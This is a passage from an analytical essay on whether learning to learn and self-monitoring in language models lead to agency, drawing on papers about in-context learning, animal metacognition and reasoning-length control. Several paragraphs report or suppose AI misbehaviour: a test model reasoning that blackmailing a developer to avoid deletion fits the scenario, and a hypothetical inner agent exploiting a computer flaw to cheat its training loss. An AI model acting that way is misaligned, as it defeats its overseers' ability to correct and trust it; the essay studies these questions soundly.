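Another explanation of in-context learning gives errors a larger role. Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to reduce the error on some examples. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022), von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues proposed that a trained transformer does something similar while it reads a prompt, even though its own weights stay fixed.

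They considered prompts made of *N* pairs (*xᵢ*, *yᵢ*), followed by a new *x* whose *y* the network must predict. If *y* is a linear function of *x*, with coefficients *W*, one step of gradient descent changes *W* by

Δ*W* = −(η/*N*) Σ (*W xᵢ* − *yᵢ*) *xᵢ*ᵀ

where η sets the size of the step. They found weights for a single simplified attention layer that make its output match the prediction after one such step. More importantly, when they trained layers of this kind from random weights, the training found either that solution or something very close to it. Networks with several layers behaved as if they were taking several steps, and learned a correction that made them better than plain gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues concluded that transformers discover learning algorithms "solely through the pressure to predict correctly", though they expected the mechanism to account for only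 part of in-context learning.

There is little reason to see the prediction error *W xᵢ* − *yᵢ* as a primitive monitor in the first step, though someone who thinks that learning to learn requires self-monitoring might do so. If *W* starts at zero, as it effectively did in their experiments when the attention weights started small, the error is −*yᵢ*, and the layer only multiplies and adds numbers from the prompt. Later layers do work on what the earlier ones left unexplained. But each step of long division also works on the remainder from the last, and nobody would say that long division involves metacognition. Nelson and Narens' definition requires a meta-level with a model of the object level, and a remainder isn't such a model.

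It is also doubtful that large language models learn this way. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, pointed out that the networks in the earlier experiments had trained only on regression problems, whereas language models train on ordinary text. In a model the size of LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta, some parts of the weights that von Oswald and colleagues constructed would have to be more than 99.99% zeros, and the real weights have far fewer. LLaMA-7B's outputs also changed when Shen and colleagues gave it the same eight examples in different orders, whereas order makes no difference to standard gradient descent, which averages over all the examples. They called the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent an open hypothesis.

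Their argument about order also counts against exact Bayesian prediction. If examples are independent of each other, as coin flips are, a Bayesian predictor makes the same prediction whatever order they come in.

Later work has not settled the matter. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove that adding examples to a prompt has the same effect on a transformer block as leaving them out and changing some of its weights. In the simplest case, the change is

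Δ*W* = (*W* δ*A*) *A*ᵀ / ‖*A*‖²

where *A* is the attention layer's output without the examples and δ*A* is the difference that the examples make to it. As the prompt gets longer, these changes form a sequence that one can write as gradient descent. But Dherin and colleagues acknowledge that any sequence of added changes can take that form, and that the result holds even for a network with random, untrained weights. The computer never carries out the weight changes either. They are a mathematically equivalent description of what it does, much as the error-correcting rule for the coin is an equivalent description of counting. Their experiments, like the earlier ones, use linear functions, for which they do find that the implicit changes track those of real training.

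*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) treats gradient descent as a way of carrying out Bayesian prediction, and notes that the gradient-descent results apply to linear and linearised cases. On this reading, the two accounts are compatible, because the Bayesian account describes which predictions the network should make and gradient descent is how it might calculate them. Neither account includes a component that assesses how well the learning is going.

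### Coin flips and large language models

Internet text doesn't come from a known prior, so the theory less obviously applies to language models. Ortega and colleagues argued that meta-learning can arise spontaneously even when all the data comes from a single source. A network with limited memory will keep returning to similar states, and the stretches of data between those returns act like separate tasks. They regarded this as a safety problem, because developers can't easily control what the network learns to learn. In *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that in-context learning follows predictably from ordinary pre-training, and they support this with experiments on artificial data. Feder and Urbanke are more cautious about text, and expect the match with Bayesian prediction to fail when the training data doesn't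 come from a stable class of sources.

Gupta, Corona and colleagues tested the coin example on language models in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025). They found that models often start with a skewed expectation about coins but then update it in a broadly Bayesian way. Deviations from Bayesian reasoning came mostly from the starting expectation and less from flawed updating.

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) found larger deviations. It gave seven open models, with 3 to 70 billion weights, 100 flips of coins with biases of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and compared the models' probability of heads with (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The predictions usually moved in the right direction, and the larger models distinguished the three coins more clearly. But the smaller models' predictions often stayed too close to one half, and the larger models' predictions often went too far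 towards 0 or 1.

Some of that overshooting may be due to the prompt, which had the models predict whether the next flip would be heads or tails. After 75 heads in 100 flips, "heads" is the right choice, and a model that learned in post-training to give the best answer could put nearly all its probability on "heads" without estimating that the coin almost always lands heads. The models, especially the smaller ones, also sometimes gave visibly different predictions when they received the flips one at a time instead of all at once.

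So language models do Bayesian inference only roughly, at best. This weakens the Bayesian account as a description of them, but it gives little support to the claim that learning to learn requires self-monitoring, because a model can approximate counting poorly without monitoring itself.

### The same dispute about animals

Psychologists had a similar argument about animals long before language models. In 1949 Harry Harlow reported that monkeys get better at learning. He gave rhesus monkeys hundreds of problems, each with a new pair of objects and food always under the same one. On the first trial of a problem, a monkey had to guess. Early in the experiment, the monkeys needed many trials to settle on the right object, but by the end they chose it on the second trial nearly every time. Binz and colleagues note that researchers have since found learning to learn in many species.

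Harlow called the acquired ability a learning set. The monkeys could have succeeded by following a simple rule of staying with an object if it had food under it and otherwise switching to the other. To follow this rule, a monkey only has to remember where the food was on the previous trial. In Bayesian terms, a monkey that has learned that exactly one object in each pair consistently has food under it can tell which one from a single observation.

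Researchers mostly use opt-out tests to find out whether animals monitor themselves. In Robert Hampton's *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember* (2001), monkeys saw a picture and, after a delay, could take a memory test on it or decline. They got a favourite food for a right answer, nothing for a wrong one, and a less attractive food for declining. On some trials they had to take the test, and they were less accurate on these than on the tests they chose, as one would expect if they declined when they couldn't remember. They also declined more often when Hampton had shown them no picture.

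The philosopher Peter Carruthers proposed a first-order explanation of such results in *Meta-cognition in Animals* (2008). Beliefs and desires come in different strengths. An animal that only weakly believes an answer is right will be only weakly drawn to the test, so a sure reward can attract it more. The strength of the belief affects the choice, but the animal doesn't need to represent that strength or think about its own mind.

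The coin predictor shows how little an opt-out test can require. Suppose it can either bet on heads, which earns 10 points if it is right and nothing if it is wrong, or take a guaranteed 7 points. After 3 heads in 4 flips, the bet is worth 6.67 points on average, so a program that maximises points takes the 7. After 30 heads in 40, the bet is worth 7.38, so the program bets. It opts out when its prediction is less certain, using only two counts and a rule for comparing payoffs.

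Hampton's test is harder to explain away than most, because the monkeys had to decide whether to take the test before it appeared, with the picture no longer in view. The trials differed in how well the monkeys remembered the picture, which is a fact about the monkeys themselves. Carruthers can still reply that a weak memory produces a weak belief, and that a weak belief is enough to explain their choices. The disagreement is partly about whether responding to the strength of a memory counts as monitoring it. Under Nelson and Narens' definition, it counts only if some part of the animal's mind carries information about the memory.

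If learning to learn requires metacognition, every species that learns to learn should also be metacognitive. Pigeons may be an exception. They get better at serial reversal, in which the experimenter repeatedly switches which of two options brings food, and they can form learning sets, though less impressively than monkeys. But *Memory Without Awareness*, a 2008 paper by Jennifer Sutton and Sara Shettleworth, reported that pigeons failed a test like Hampton's, because they were no more accurate on the memory tests they chose than on the ones they had to take.

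This is suggestive but not decisive evidence against the first claim. Other researchers have since reported some signs of metacognition in pigeons, and an animal can fail an opt-out test because it didn't understand the options. The monkeys learn to learn and pass opt-out tests, but that doesn't establish the claim either. Even if Carruthers is wrong and they do monitor themselves, that would show only that one species has both abilities.

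### Learners with limited computation

The best reply in defense of self-monitoring is that real learners can't carry out the Bayesian calculation. The proof compares all possible predictors, regardless of how much computation they need. But as Binz and colleagues point out, the computation needed for exact inference grows exponentially with the number of unknowns, so in most realistic problems any learner has to approximate. Its predictions can then be wrong because the world is uncertain or because its own calculation is inaccurate. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) calls a trained model's shortfall from the Bayesian optimum the "Bayes gap". Unlike an ideal predictor, a limited one has such a gap and might benefit from tracking it.

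Suppose a model assigns 90% probability to its preferred answer on two kinds of yes-or-no question. On the first kind, the answer is right 90% of the time. On the second, the model's calculation often fails, and the answer is right only 60% of the time. If the model assigned 60% on the second kind instead, its average loss on those questions would fall from 1.42 to 0.97 bits. Training on prediction alone would therefore reward the model for distinguishing the two kinds.

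The model could often do this without monitoring itself. If the second kind consists of long multiplications, it can learn to spread its probability more widely whenever the input contains one. Self-monitoring would have an advantage when the two kinds look alike and the only easily computed clue is in the model's own processing, such as two parts of the network arriving at different answers. Although the input determines the processing, and so in principle determines whether the calculation will fail, a limited network may have no easier way to predict a failure than to monitor the calculation itself.

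This makes it quite plausible that large models trained only to predict would develop self-monitoring. It doesn't show that learning to learn requires self-monitoring, because limited learners have other options. Binz and colleagues describe meta-learned models that cope with limited resources by adopting simple rules of thumb like those people use. The two-layer transformers that missed the hidden pairs were also limited, and they still learned from their input, only less efficiently. The larger models over-updated on coin flips, and if that isn't an effect of the question, it is the kind of error a good internal monitor could correct.

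A learner also gains more from tracking its errors when it can do more about them. A transformer sends every token through the same stack of layers, so within a single prediction it can do little more than adjust its probabilities. A system that can choose to keep working on a problem benefits more from estimating how likely its current answer is to be wrong, because that helps it decide whether further computation is worthwhile.

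## The case that self-monitoring is, or grows into, agency

The main reason to call self-monitoring a form of agency is that deciding whether to keep thinking, and about what, looks a lot like deciding what to do.

### Choosing what to compute

Around 1990, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treated deliberation as a series of decisions, as Hay, Russell and colleagues recount in *Selecting Computations* (2014). The object-level decision is which action to take in the real world. The metalevel decision is which computation to run before acting, if any. For a single computation *c*, the value of computation is

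VOC(*c*) = expected worth of the best choice after *c* − expected worth of the best choice now − cost of *c*

*Learning to select computations* (2017) gives the full definition, which also includes the benefits and costs of any further computations that *c* makes worthwhile. A system should stop thinking and act when no computation has a positive value.

Suppose option A is worth 10, and option B is worth either 14 or 2 with equal probability. B is worth 8 on average, so a system that acts at once picks A and gets 10. Suppose the system could first run a computation that reveals what B is worth but reduces its payoff by 1. Half the time it would find that B is worth 14 and switch to it, and half the time it would keep A. Its average payoff would be (14 + 10)/2 = 12 before the reduction and 11 after it, so thinking first would gain it 1.

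Thinking has value here only because it might change the choice. If A were worth 13, the computation would add 0.5 on average, less than the 1 deducted for doing it, so the system should just take A. If A were worth 3, it should just take B. With these numbers, thinking is worthwhile when A is worth between 4 and 12. Hay and colleagues prove that when one option's value is known, the values that make thinking worthwhile always form a single range like this. They also show that a system that looks only one computation ahead tends to stop too early, because it can take several computations to change a decision.

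To apply the rule, a system needs an estimate of what its own computation would reveal and how likely that is to change its choice. This estimate is information about its own processing, and using it to decide whether to continue or stop is control, so the system has metacognition in Nelson and Narens' sense. It also chooses among alternatives by their expected results, which is a large part of agency.

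But *Learning to select computations* specifies that computations "have no external effects", so they change only the system's beliefs. Hay and colleagues show that this matters in practice. Algorithms for slot-machine problems, in which every trial is a real action with a real payout, are poorly suited to choosing simulations. They avoid options that look bad, though simulating a bad option takes no more computation than simulating a good one, and they have no rule for when to stop. New methods designed for choosing simulations did better at Go. The theory also takes the worth of A and B as given. It describes how a system should think to achieve a goal, and it works equally well whether the system has that goal or a programmer entered the values.

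In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern treats the distinction between computing and acting as much less important. The essay replies to Holden Karnofsky, who had suggested building AI as a tool, like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but doesn't drive the car. Gwern argues that agents will beat tools in two ways. They are worth more to users, who care more about reaching their destination than about getting directions. They are also better at inference and learning, because the methods that select actions can also select what to compute. A network can choose which parts of its input to attend to and how long to continue a computation. It can also choose examples during training and experiments outside it. Gwern sees no hard boundary between an algorithm and its environment, only a series of layers, and the more of them the algorithm can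 model and control, the more it can do.

This is a good argument that choosing actions helps with tasks that don't look like action. It defines agency too broadly to show that self-monitoring is agency. Gwern counts attention as a choice, and every transformer uses attention, so even the smallest version of GPT-3 would have been slightly agentic. The argument better supports the claim that self-monitoring scales to agency, since a developer who gains something by letting a system control its own computation may gain more by letting it act. But a system can control more and more without acquiring a broader goal. AlphaGo, one of Gwern's examples, first learned to predict human moves and then became superhuman by playing against itself, and its extra control still served the goal of winning at Go.

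The philosopher Joëlle Proust gives a more careful basis for the claim that self-monitoring is agency. In *A plea for mental acts* (2001), she defined mental action as the capacity to reach desired mental states by monitoring one's own mental processes, as in trying to remember a name. In the blog post *Epistemic Norms and Rationality* (2016), she wrote that someone solving a problem has to judge whether it is worth solving and whether they can solve it, keep track of the time and effort, give up if they are getting nowhere, and check the answer. Someone acting on the world goes through similar steps.

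Proust still thinks mental actions differ from ordinary ones. Practical reasons determine whether a problem is worth solving and how long to spend on it, but an answer's usefulness has no bearing on whether it is right. In an interview with Richard Marshall, she added that the two kinds of action rely on different feedback. Someone reaching for a cup can see their hand miss it, while someone trying to recall a word gets very little feedback from the environment and relies on signs such as taking longer than usual. The two also differ in purpose. In *Mental acts as natural kinds*, Proust writes that mental acts serve to control and improve cognitive efficiency.

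The link between metacognition and mental agency is also disputed. In a review of Proust's book *The Philosophy of Metacognition*, Kourken Michaelian explains that defenders of the rival view, such as Carruthers, largely deny the link. They hold that metacognition consists of attributing mental states to oneself, using the same ability that people use to attribute them to others. Proust thinks this leaves out most of metacognition, but she accepts that people sometimes judge their own abilities from stereotypes without monitoring any performance. Her definition seems to cover these judgements too, so even on her account, some metacognition involves no mental action.

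Mental action may also require very little. A reader of the 2016 post objected that he finds his missing shoes while reading texts on his phone, apparently without going through any of Proust's steps. Proust replied that his brain still has to select the right routine and to stop searching when, and only when, the search succeeds. If that is enough for mental action, a program with a suitable stopping rule comes close to mental agency.

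### A network that stops when it is confident

Several research groups have built such programs. Language models trained to reason write out long chains of intermediate steps and often keep checking an answer that no longer changes. Wang, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Thinking*, stop the reasoning when the model is confident enough or when the problem looks unsolvable. *Settle* (2026) finds the point in completed reasoning after which the answer stayed the same, and trains the model itself to stop at such points. Compared with cutting the original model off at 4,096 tokens, this improved accuracy by 7.03 points and used 6.8% fewer tokens. *Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason* (2026) trains the model to decide whether to begin a long chain of reasoning at all.

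A network like this may well monitor itself. One part could register that the answer has settled, and another could act on that. But the network might instead respond to phrases that usually come near the end of the written reasoning, so we need evidence from inside the network to tell. Even if it does monitor itself, it isn't an agent in the fuller sense, because it doesn't stop in order to affect the world. Its objective also comes from outside. In Wang and colleagues' system, for example, the user sets the acceptable risk of error.

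The main objection to the second claim is that regulating one's own computation towards a fixed objective is different from pursuing goals in the world. If the network has metacognition but no agency, it refutes both the claim that self-monitoring is agency and the claim that it requires agency. Someone could still call self-monitoring agency by counting control over one's own computation as agency, but then the claim gives no reason to expect a self-monitoring model to have goals that outlast a prompt.

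Some current models also fall well short of the ideal that makes it attractive to equate self-monitoring with agency. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, gave reasoning models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics problems. Each problem showed its point value, and one token budget covered the whole exam. A system that followed the value of computation would look for the problems that offered the most points for the least work. The models mostly worked through the problems in the order they appeared. In exams of 20, effort had a correlation of −0.48 with position, meaning later problems tended to get less, and only 0.11 with points.

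The models spent more tokens on harder problems, but the correlation fell from 0.33 to 0.11 as the exams got longer. Fan and colleagues infer that the models kept going once they had started a hard problem, without having allocated more effort to it beforehand. Telling the models to plan spread their effort more evenly but didn't direct it to the valuable problems. The study covered five open models with 7 to 32 billion weights and two versions of DeepSeek-V4, so stronger models might do better. But the results show that a model can adjust how long it thinks without weighing the value of thinking longer.

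Developers could turn a stopping network into an agent one step at a time. At first, the network reads medical scans and stops when it is 95% sure of a diagnosis. If its developers let it order a second scan when it is unsure, it acts on the world, but only to get the diagnosis right. If they let it choose treatments, it has to estimate how each treatment would affect the patient, which the stopping rule did not require. If they make the patient's health its objective, it pursues a goal in the world, at least for that patient. If it keeps that goal from one patient to the next, perhaps leaving a bed free for someone who may arrive tomorrow, it has agency in the fuller sense.

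The developers added actions, estimates of the actions' effects, a goal about the world, and persistence. They added no self-monitoring, and the network could have used the same confidence estimate throughout.

They might not have needed to change the objective, however. Gwern repeats the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warning that a question-answering system could make its questions easier by simplifying or controlling the world. A network that is scored only on its predictions about patients, but also chooses their treatments, could learn to favour treatments with predictable outcomes. Its objective, which seemed purely internal, would then have become a goal about the world. This is a serious possibility, but it requires that the network can take actions that influence its score and that training rewards it for doing so. A network that can only stop or continue cannot make its patients more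 predictable, however well it monitors itself.

### Having something at stake

The claim that self-monitoring *requires* agency needs a different argument. Monitoring takes effort, so perhaps only a system with something to lose has a reason to do it.

A related argument on LessWrong holds that robust agency in a changing or hostile environment requires an agent to actively maintain a self. Thinking uses resources, but failing to think at the right moment can do more harm, as it could for an 18th-century ship whose crew needed nautical calculations in time to avoid a wreck. On this view, some self has to bear both consequences and weigh them against each other, and agents that fail to do so don't last long. Even a bacterium corrects the difference between its current state and the one it needs to maintain.

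This reasoning infers a self from agency, whereas the claim that self-monitoring "requires" agency infers agency from self-monitoring. Even if every robust agent has a self, something could monitor itself without being an agent, just as penguins have wings but can't fly. The LessWrong reasoning does suggest that self-monitoring and agency could increase together, because the demands of acting in the world could lead a model that had become an agent to monitor itself.

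Control over one's thinking needs some objective, because nobody can calculate the value of a computation without knowing what the options are worth. Proust similarly says that practical reasons drive decisions about which problems deserve effort. The idea about stakes is right to that extent, but the stakes can belong to someone else. When a reasoning model stops early, its developer saves money, and when a speech-recognition program prompts a caller to repeat a word, the company avoids a mistaken order. Training can also produce self-monitoring in a network with no stakes of its own, if monitoring improves its predictions.

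A system with a lot at stake might do better without self-monitoring. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, point out that deciding what to compute takes time and is often harder than the original decision. They recommend looking for the best program a given machine can run, whatever its internal design. That program could rely on fast habits and never assess its own thinking. It would still fit their definition of an agent, which depends only on what the agent perceives and does.

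### Heuristics that build heuristics

In *Towards Gears-Level Understanding of Agency*, Thane Ruthenis describes how meta-learning could grow into agency. A network learns to play platform games, in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles. At first, it has only simple heuristics, such as jumping when a projectile approaches. If jump height varies from level to level, training favours a network that checks how high the character can jump and adjusts its other heuristics to match. Ruthenis calls this trivial meta-learning because the network adjusts a known quantity in a known way. Ruthenis puts GPT-3's learning from examples in the same category.

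The crucial step comes when known adjustments are no longer enough. Suppose that jumping also fires a weapon on some levels, and that there are vases the character shouldn't break. With many such rules, the network can't memorise a response to every combination. It has to build new heuristics while it plays, and Ruthenis argues that it can do this only if it represents what the heuristics are for. It would then contain a goal and a process that searches for ways to achieve it. At first it would experiment in the game, but once it had a model of the game, it could test plans before acting.

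Ruthenis expects planning to come to control the network's behavior. Where planning and the old heuristics lead to different actions, training gives more weight to whichever works better. Planning has the advantage in unfamiliar situations, and it leads the character into more of them, so its advantage grows. No single component has to be "the agent" in this account, because agency consists of heuristics for building and using other heuristics.

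Ruthenis calls the story speculative and expects its details to be wrong, but it is one of the more useful defences of "scales to" because it describes a mechanism. The network that stops when it is confident would, like GPT-3, belong to an early stage, since it adjusts only the length of its reasoning.

But the game-playing network acts on an environment from the start, and its training rewards it for doing well there. The story explains how such a system could become a more capable and general agent, but not how a system without actions would acquire them. A text predictor facing an unfamiliar kind of passage may also need a standard for adjusting its heuristics, but it can use how well they fit the text so far. For planning to take over, the network's choices must also affect what it encounters next. In ordinary pre-training, the text is fixed, so the network's predictions don't change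 what comes next. In reinforcement learning, the model's own attempts determine what it learns from, so the story is much more plausible for models trained to act.

Ruthenis later predicted in *A Bear Case* (2025) that no known way of improving AI would be enough to reach artificial general intelligence.

### Predicting oneself

*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* (2026) describes how agency could develop from prediction. A chess player who has blundered may move quickly and casually afterwards to avoid alerting the opponent, which requires thinking about how they appear to the opponent. The essay argues that post-training creates a similar need in language models. Because post-training rewards responses that people like, it encourages a model to represent what users want and what they expect of the model, and therefore to represent itself.

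The essay then defines actions and goals as special kinds of belief. An action is, roughly, a belief that becomes more likely to be true when the predictor holds it. "I grab that glass of water" is an action if believing it leads to the grabbing. A goal is a belief that the predictor considers probable and that depends on its actions. "I will be hydrated" is a goal if it depends on drinking the water. "The sun will rise" isn't a goal because it doesn't depend on the predictor's actions. "I will freeze" does depend on them, but the predictor considers it improbable, so it isn't a goal either. On these definitions, a system can have goals without a reward or a utility function, if it predicts itself and can act.

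These goals don't have to last. A base model halfway through a limerick predicts a rhyme, and whether the rhyme appears depends on the words it outputs. By the essay's definitions, it plausibly has the goal of rhyming, but this goal disappears with the prompt. The definitions also seem to turn some fears into goals. An actor who forgets her lines because expecting to forget them made her tense would have forgetting as a goal. The essay acknowledges a different gap, since an athlete can pursue an Olympic medal for years while considering it unlikely. It suggests that a lasting bias towards a belief could play the role of a long-term goal, but does not yet have a full mathematical model.

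The essay's main example also gives little sign of persistent goals. Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3.1 Pro often behaved unethically in test scenarios even when its reasoning showed that it had identified them as artificial. It behaved better when it treated a scenario as a trap than when it treated it as a puzzle or a simulation. In one case, it wrote that blackmailing a developer to avoid deletion "perfectly fits the scenario." According to the essay, Gemini continued each scenario in the way that seemed most coherent. If so, its behaviour depended on the kind of story it seemed to be in, and it had no stable preference about being deleted.

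Representing what a user expects is also different from monitoring one's own thinking. A model can represent that a user wants a confident answer without registering whether its answer is likely to be right. The essay derives metacognition from modelling other minds, which fits Carruthers' view better than Proust's. Proust argues that metacognition has a separate function, detecting one's own errors in time to correct them, and that animals such as macaques can do this without being able to read minds. These two views offer the best philosophical support for the second claim, but they are hard to combine. Proust's view supports a close link between metacognition and mental agency but not the idea that metacognition comes from modelling others, while Carruthers' view supports that idea but largely denies the link.

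Even in the essay's account, self-prediction does not give a model the means to act. The essay attributes the growing autonomy of language models to the systems around them and to post-training. The network that stops when it is confident could still only stop or continue, even if it could predict exactly when it would stop.

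## The case that a larger predictor need not become an agent

The two sentences linking meta-learning to agency were a reply to a sceptical comment posted in October 2023 under Zack Davis's dialogue *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes*. In the dialogue, a pessimist compares a language model to a captured alien whose captors force her to act in a play. She can learn her lines and dance as instructed, but that gives little assurance about what a more intelligent alien would do. The sceptic objected that the pessimist was assuming there is an actress, as if a superintelligent system had to be a superintelligent agent with its own goals behind the characters it plays. The sceptic saw no evidence that GPT-4 or any other language model contained such an agent.

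Language models improved enormously from GPT-2 to GPT-4, but the sceptic saw no parallel trend towards agency. On this view, the extra intelligence went into predicting text "directly, without the middleman", where the middleman is an inner agent that predicts well because doing so serves its goals. A much larger model might still have no goals, because the loss function, the measure of error that pre-training lowers, doesn't require any.

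The observation about GPT-2 to GPT-4 is fairly weak evidence. The sceptic cited no measurements, and most people used a post-trained GPT-4, so few could compare the base models. The argument about the loss function is better because it doesn't depend on what anyone had noticed by 2023.

### What the loss rewards

During pre-training, the network receives the actual next token regardless of what it predicted, so its predictions can't change the text it has to predict later.

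Suppose half of the documents with a certain opening continue as shopping lists and half as poems. Once the type is clear, predicting the rest adds 10 bits of loss for a list and 50 bits for a poem. A network that assigns each type a probability of 50% has a loss of 1 bit at the point where the documents diverge. A network that favours the easier type, assigning lists 90%, has an average loss of 1.74 bits there. This doesn't reduce its later loss, which still averages 30 bits because half the documents are still poems.

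The result would be different if the network wrote the continuation itself and the algorithm scored its predictions of that text. Writing a list 90% of the time would reduce the average later loss from 30 bits to 14, so training would reward steering towards lists. Pre-training doesn't work this way, which is why the sceptic wrote that GPTs do not try to steer text towards easier continuations.

Pre-training rewards some preparation. Attention lets later predictions draw on earlier computations, so a network can benefit from working out a character's motive before the motive affects the plot. But this preparation only changes how well the network predicts the plot, not the plot itself.

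Base models do sometimes get stuck repeating a phrase, which makes their text very easy to predict. One of Davis's characters calls this degenerate behaviour and points out that a simple program loop could produce the same output. Quintin Pope, in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, similarly distinguishes what a system does from what it wants. He argues that machine learning systems predict things but don't try to make the world more predictable, just as people see without making it a priority to see well in the long term.

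The sceptic also posed two hypothetical questions without answering them. The first was whether GPT-1000, a vastly superhuman base model, would be more agentic than the GPT-4 base model, and if so, why. GPT-1000 could even invert hash functions, which scramble data in a way meant to be impossible to reverse. The second was whether a perfect predictor, which always gives the exact probability of each continuation of natural text, would behave as if it had an agent inside.

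A perfect predictor probably wouldn't be an agent. Given the first half of a chess game between beginners, it would put a lot of probability on blunders, and given one between grandmasters, it would favour strong moves. A system that wanted to win would play well in both games. The perfect predictor would need to understand how to win, but its outputs would show no preference for winning, because only one set of probabilities is correct for each prompt.

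This doesn't settle the matter for GPT-1000. An agent could predict accurately for reasons of its own, so good predictions can't rule one out. Natural text also doesn't determine what should follow a prompt unlike anything people have written, and an inner agent could have more influence over the response to such a prompt. Any real network also has to approximate the perfect predictor with limited computation, and several replies in the thread discuss what those approximations might contain.

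### Could agency help with prediction?

One reader imagined a prompt in which someone gives the hash of a password they have just made up, and the next tokens are the password. A person who had to predict those tokens could try many candidates on a computer, or pay the password's creator $5 to reveal it. The reader argued that if GPTs never find such strategies at any size, they won't reach human level by themselves, because agency is part of ordinary human intelligence.

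The example does show that acting can improve prediction. If the password consists of eight random letters and digits, each with 62 possibilities, a predictor that can't recover it incurs a loss of 8 × log₂ 62, or about 48 bits, while one that paid the $5 would incur almost no prediction loss.

The sceptic replied that a GPT has to predict the password immediately after the prompt, so it cannot persuade anyone first. The reader agreed that this was the limitation. A person who could act before answering would probably succeed. A future version of AutoGPT, a program that lets a language model plan and act in a loop, might also succeed, though the reader expected the 2023 versions to fail.

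This is a good reason for developers to connect predictors to tools, but it isn't evidence that a larger predictor will become an agent by itself. In pre-training, nobody is there to accept the $5, so the algorithm can't reward a network for offering it. If agency is necessary for some predictions, a network that can't act will stay bad at them. GPT-1000 could recover the password by calculation, so it wouldn't need to act.

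Another reader pointed out that no network can calculate the probabilities of text exactly, so it must use a vast number of shortcuts, and an inner agent might be as good as any other. This argument is more plausible. To predict a general's letters, a network may have to work out what the general would plan, so some part of it may search for ways to achieve a goal. But the goal is the general's, and a few pages later the network may have to work out what the enemy would plan.

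An inner agent with its own lasting goal seems a less efficient way to predict than predicting directly. The agent would have to work out that accurate predictions serve its goal before making them, and a network with limited computation could do better by using all of it to predict. But training doesn't always find the most efficient network, and the extra step might take little computation in a network that can already plan. The inefficiency therefore makes an inner agent less likely but doesn't rule it out.

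Another worry in the thread was that a model containing a hidden agent could score higher by cheating. The agent might infer that it is a program, exploit a flaw in the computer running it, and read the text it is supposed to predict. This would lower the loss if it worked. But gradient descent improves a network through small changes, and developing half of such an attack does not improve the network's predictions. A base model also only outputs probabilities during pre-training, so it has very few means of attack.

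There is evidence that transformers learn optimisation algorithms, such as the gradient descent that von Oswald and colleagues studied, so something inside a predictor may be able to optimise. But fitting a line to numbers in a prompt is a goal only in a limited sense, because the target is already in the prompt and the process ends with the prediction.

Perhaps the best general reason for caution is that meta-learning was a surprise. *The Scaling Hypothesis* takes this and GPT-3's other successes as a sign that AI researchers "have no coherent model of how AI progress happens". If they failed to predict meta-learning, they could also be wrong about agency. However, learning from earlier text lowers the loss, which explains why pre-training would produce meta-learning, even though few people foresaw it. It is much harder to see how lasting goals would lower the loss of a network whose predictions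 don't affect anything.

### Base models as a counterexample

If the first two claims hold without exception, everything that learns to learn is an agent. Base models learn to learn in context, so if they aren't agents, at least one of the claims is false. The networks that tallied coin flips are evidence against the first claim, and a network that uses its confidence only to decide when to stop reasoning would be evidence against the second.

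A defender can reply that in-context learning is not full meta-learning. Brown and colleagues acknowledged that GPT-3 may only have recognised tasks from its training. This reply works less well for Feder and Urbanke's small transformers, which had to learn something about a new code from each sequence. They were trained only to predict, and it would be odd to call them agents.

The defender could then set a higher standard for learning to learn, such as choosing what to learn and finding better ways to learn it. The case for self-monitoring is strongest under that standard. But the claim wouldn't cover base models of any size, because they don't choose their training data, so it would no longer be a reason to expect larger ones to become agents.

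The other possible answer is that base models have agency. One of Davis's characters says that a simulation of an agent is an agent, and a reader in the thread agreed. An influential essay from Conjecture, an AI safety company, describes GPT as a simulator. According to the essay, GPT doesn't seem to be an agent overall, but a prompt can make it behave in goal-directed ways, and it can simulate both agents and non-agents.

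If we count simulated characters as agents, a base model continuing a negotiation contains a buyer who wants a lower price and a seller who wants a higher one. Neither goal belongs to the model, which has to predict both sides. Another participant in the thread noted that the characters' inputs and outputs also differ from the model's, since the model's text alternates between the two speakers.

The bigger problem for the strict claims is that a base model can learn in context when it isn't simulating anyone with a goal, as when it continues a list of translated sentences. The claims require an agent there too. A defender could reply that the agent is hidden, like the alien actress, and behaviour alone can't rule this out. But if the only reason to believe in the hidden agent is that the claims imply it, base models don't support the claims. Independent evidence would have to come from inside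 the network.

Someone who holds only that self-monitoring *scales to* agency can say that the GPT-4 base model was too early a stage. They would still need to explain what GPT-1000's training would add, since it would use the same loss function.

*Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* defines the systems people should worry about as those in the same class as humans, and argues that any apparent safety of current models shows only that they are outside that class. That may be right, and it is a good reason not to infer from the safety of base models that all future AI will be safe. But if current models are outside the class, we can also learn little from their progress about whether larger transformers will enter it.

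### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues want to build Scientist AI, a very capable predictor that isn't an agent. It would explain the world and answer questions with probabilities, without pursuing goals.

The paper proposing Scientist AI divides agency into three parts, each a matter of degree. Intelligence is the ability to learn and reason. Affordances are the actions available to a system. Goal-directedness means preferring one outcome in the environment to another, all else being equal. The paper argues that removing any one of these would prevent most ways of losing control of an AI. Scientist AI would have no goals, and its only action would be to give probabilities.

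Bengio and colleagues' idea of goal-directedness makes the sceptic's point about the loss function more precise. If a program predicts whether patients have a tumour, and knows only that half of them do, the ordinary loss is lowest when it predicts 50% for each patient. If its designers make the loss count double for patients with tumours, the lowest loss comes at 67%. The evidence is the same, so the difference comes from a preference the designers added. They count a program with the ordinary loss as not goal-directed, and say the same of a language model that has learned only to model human text. Such a model usually gets goals from post-training, or from a harness that puts them in its prompts.

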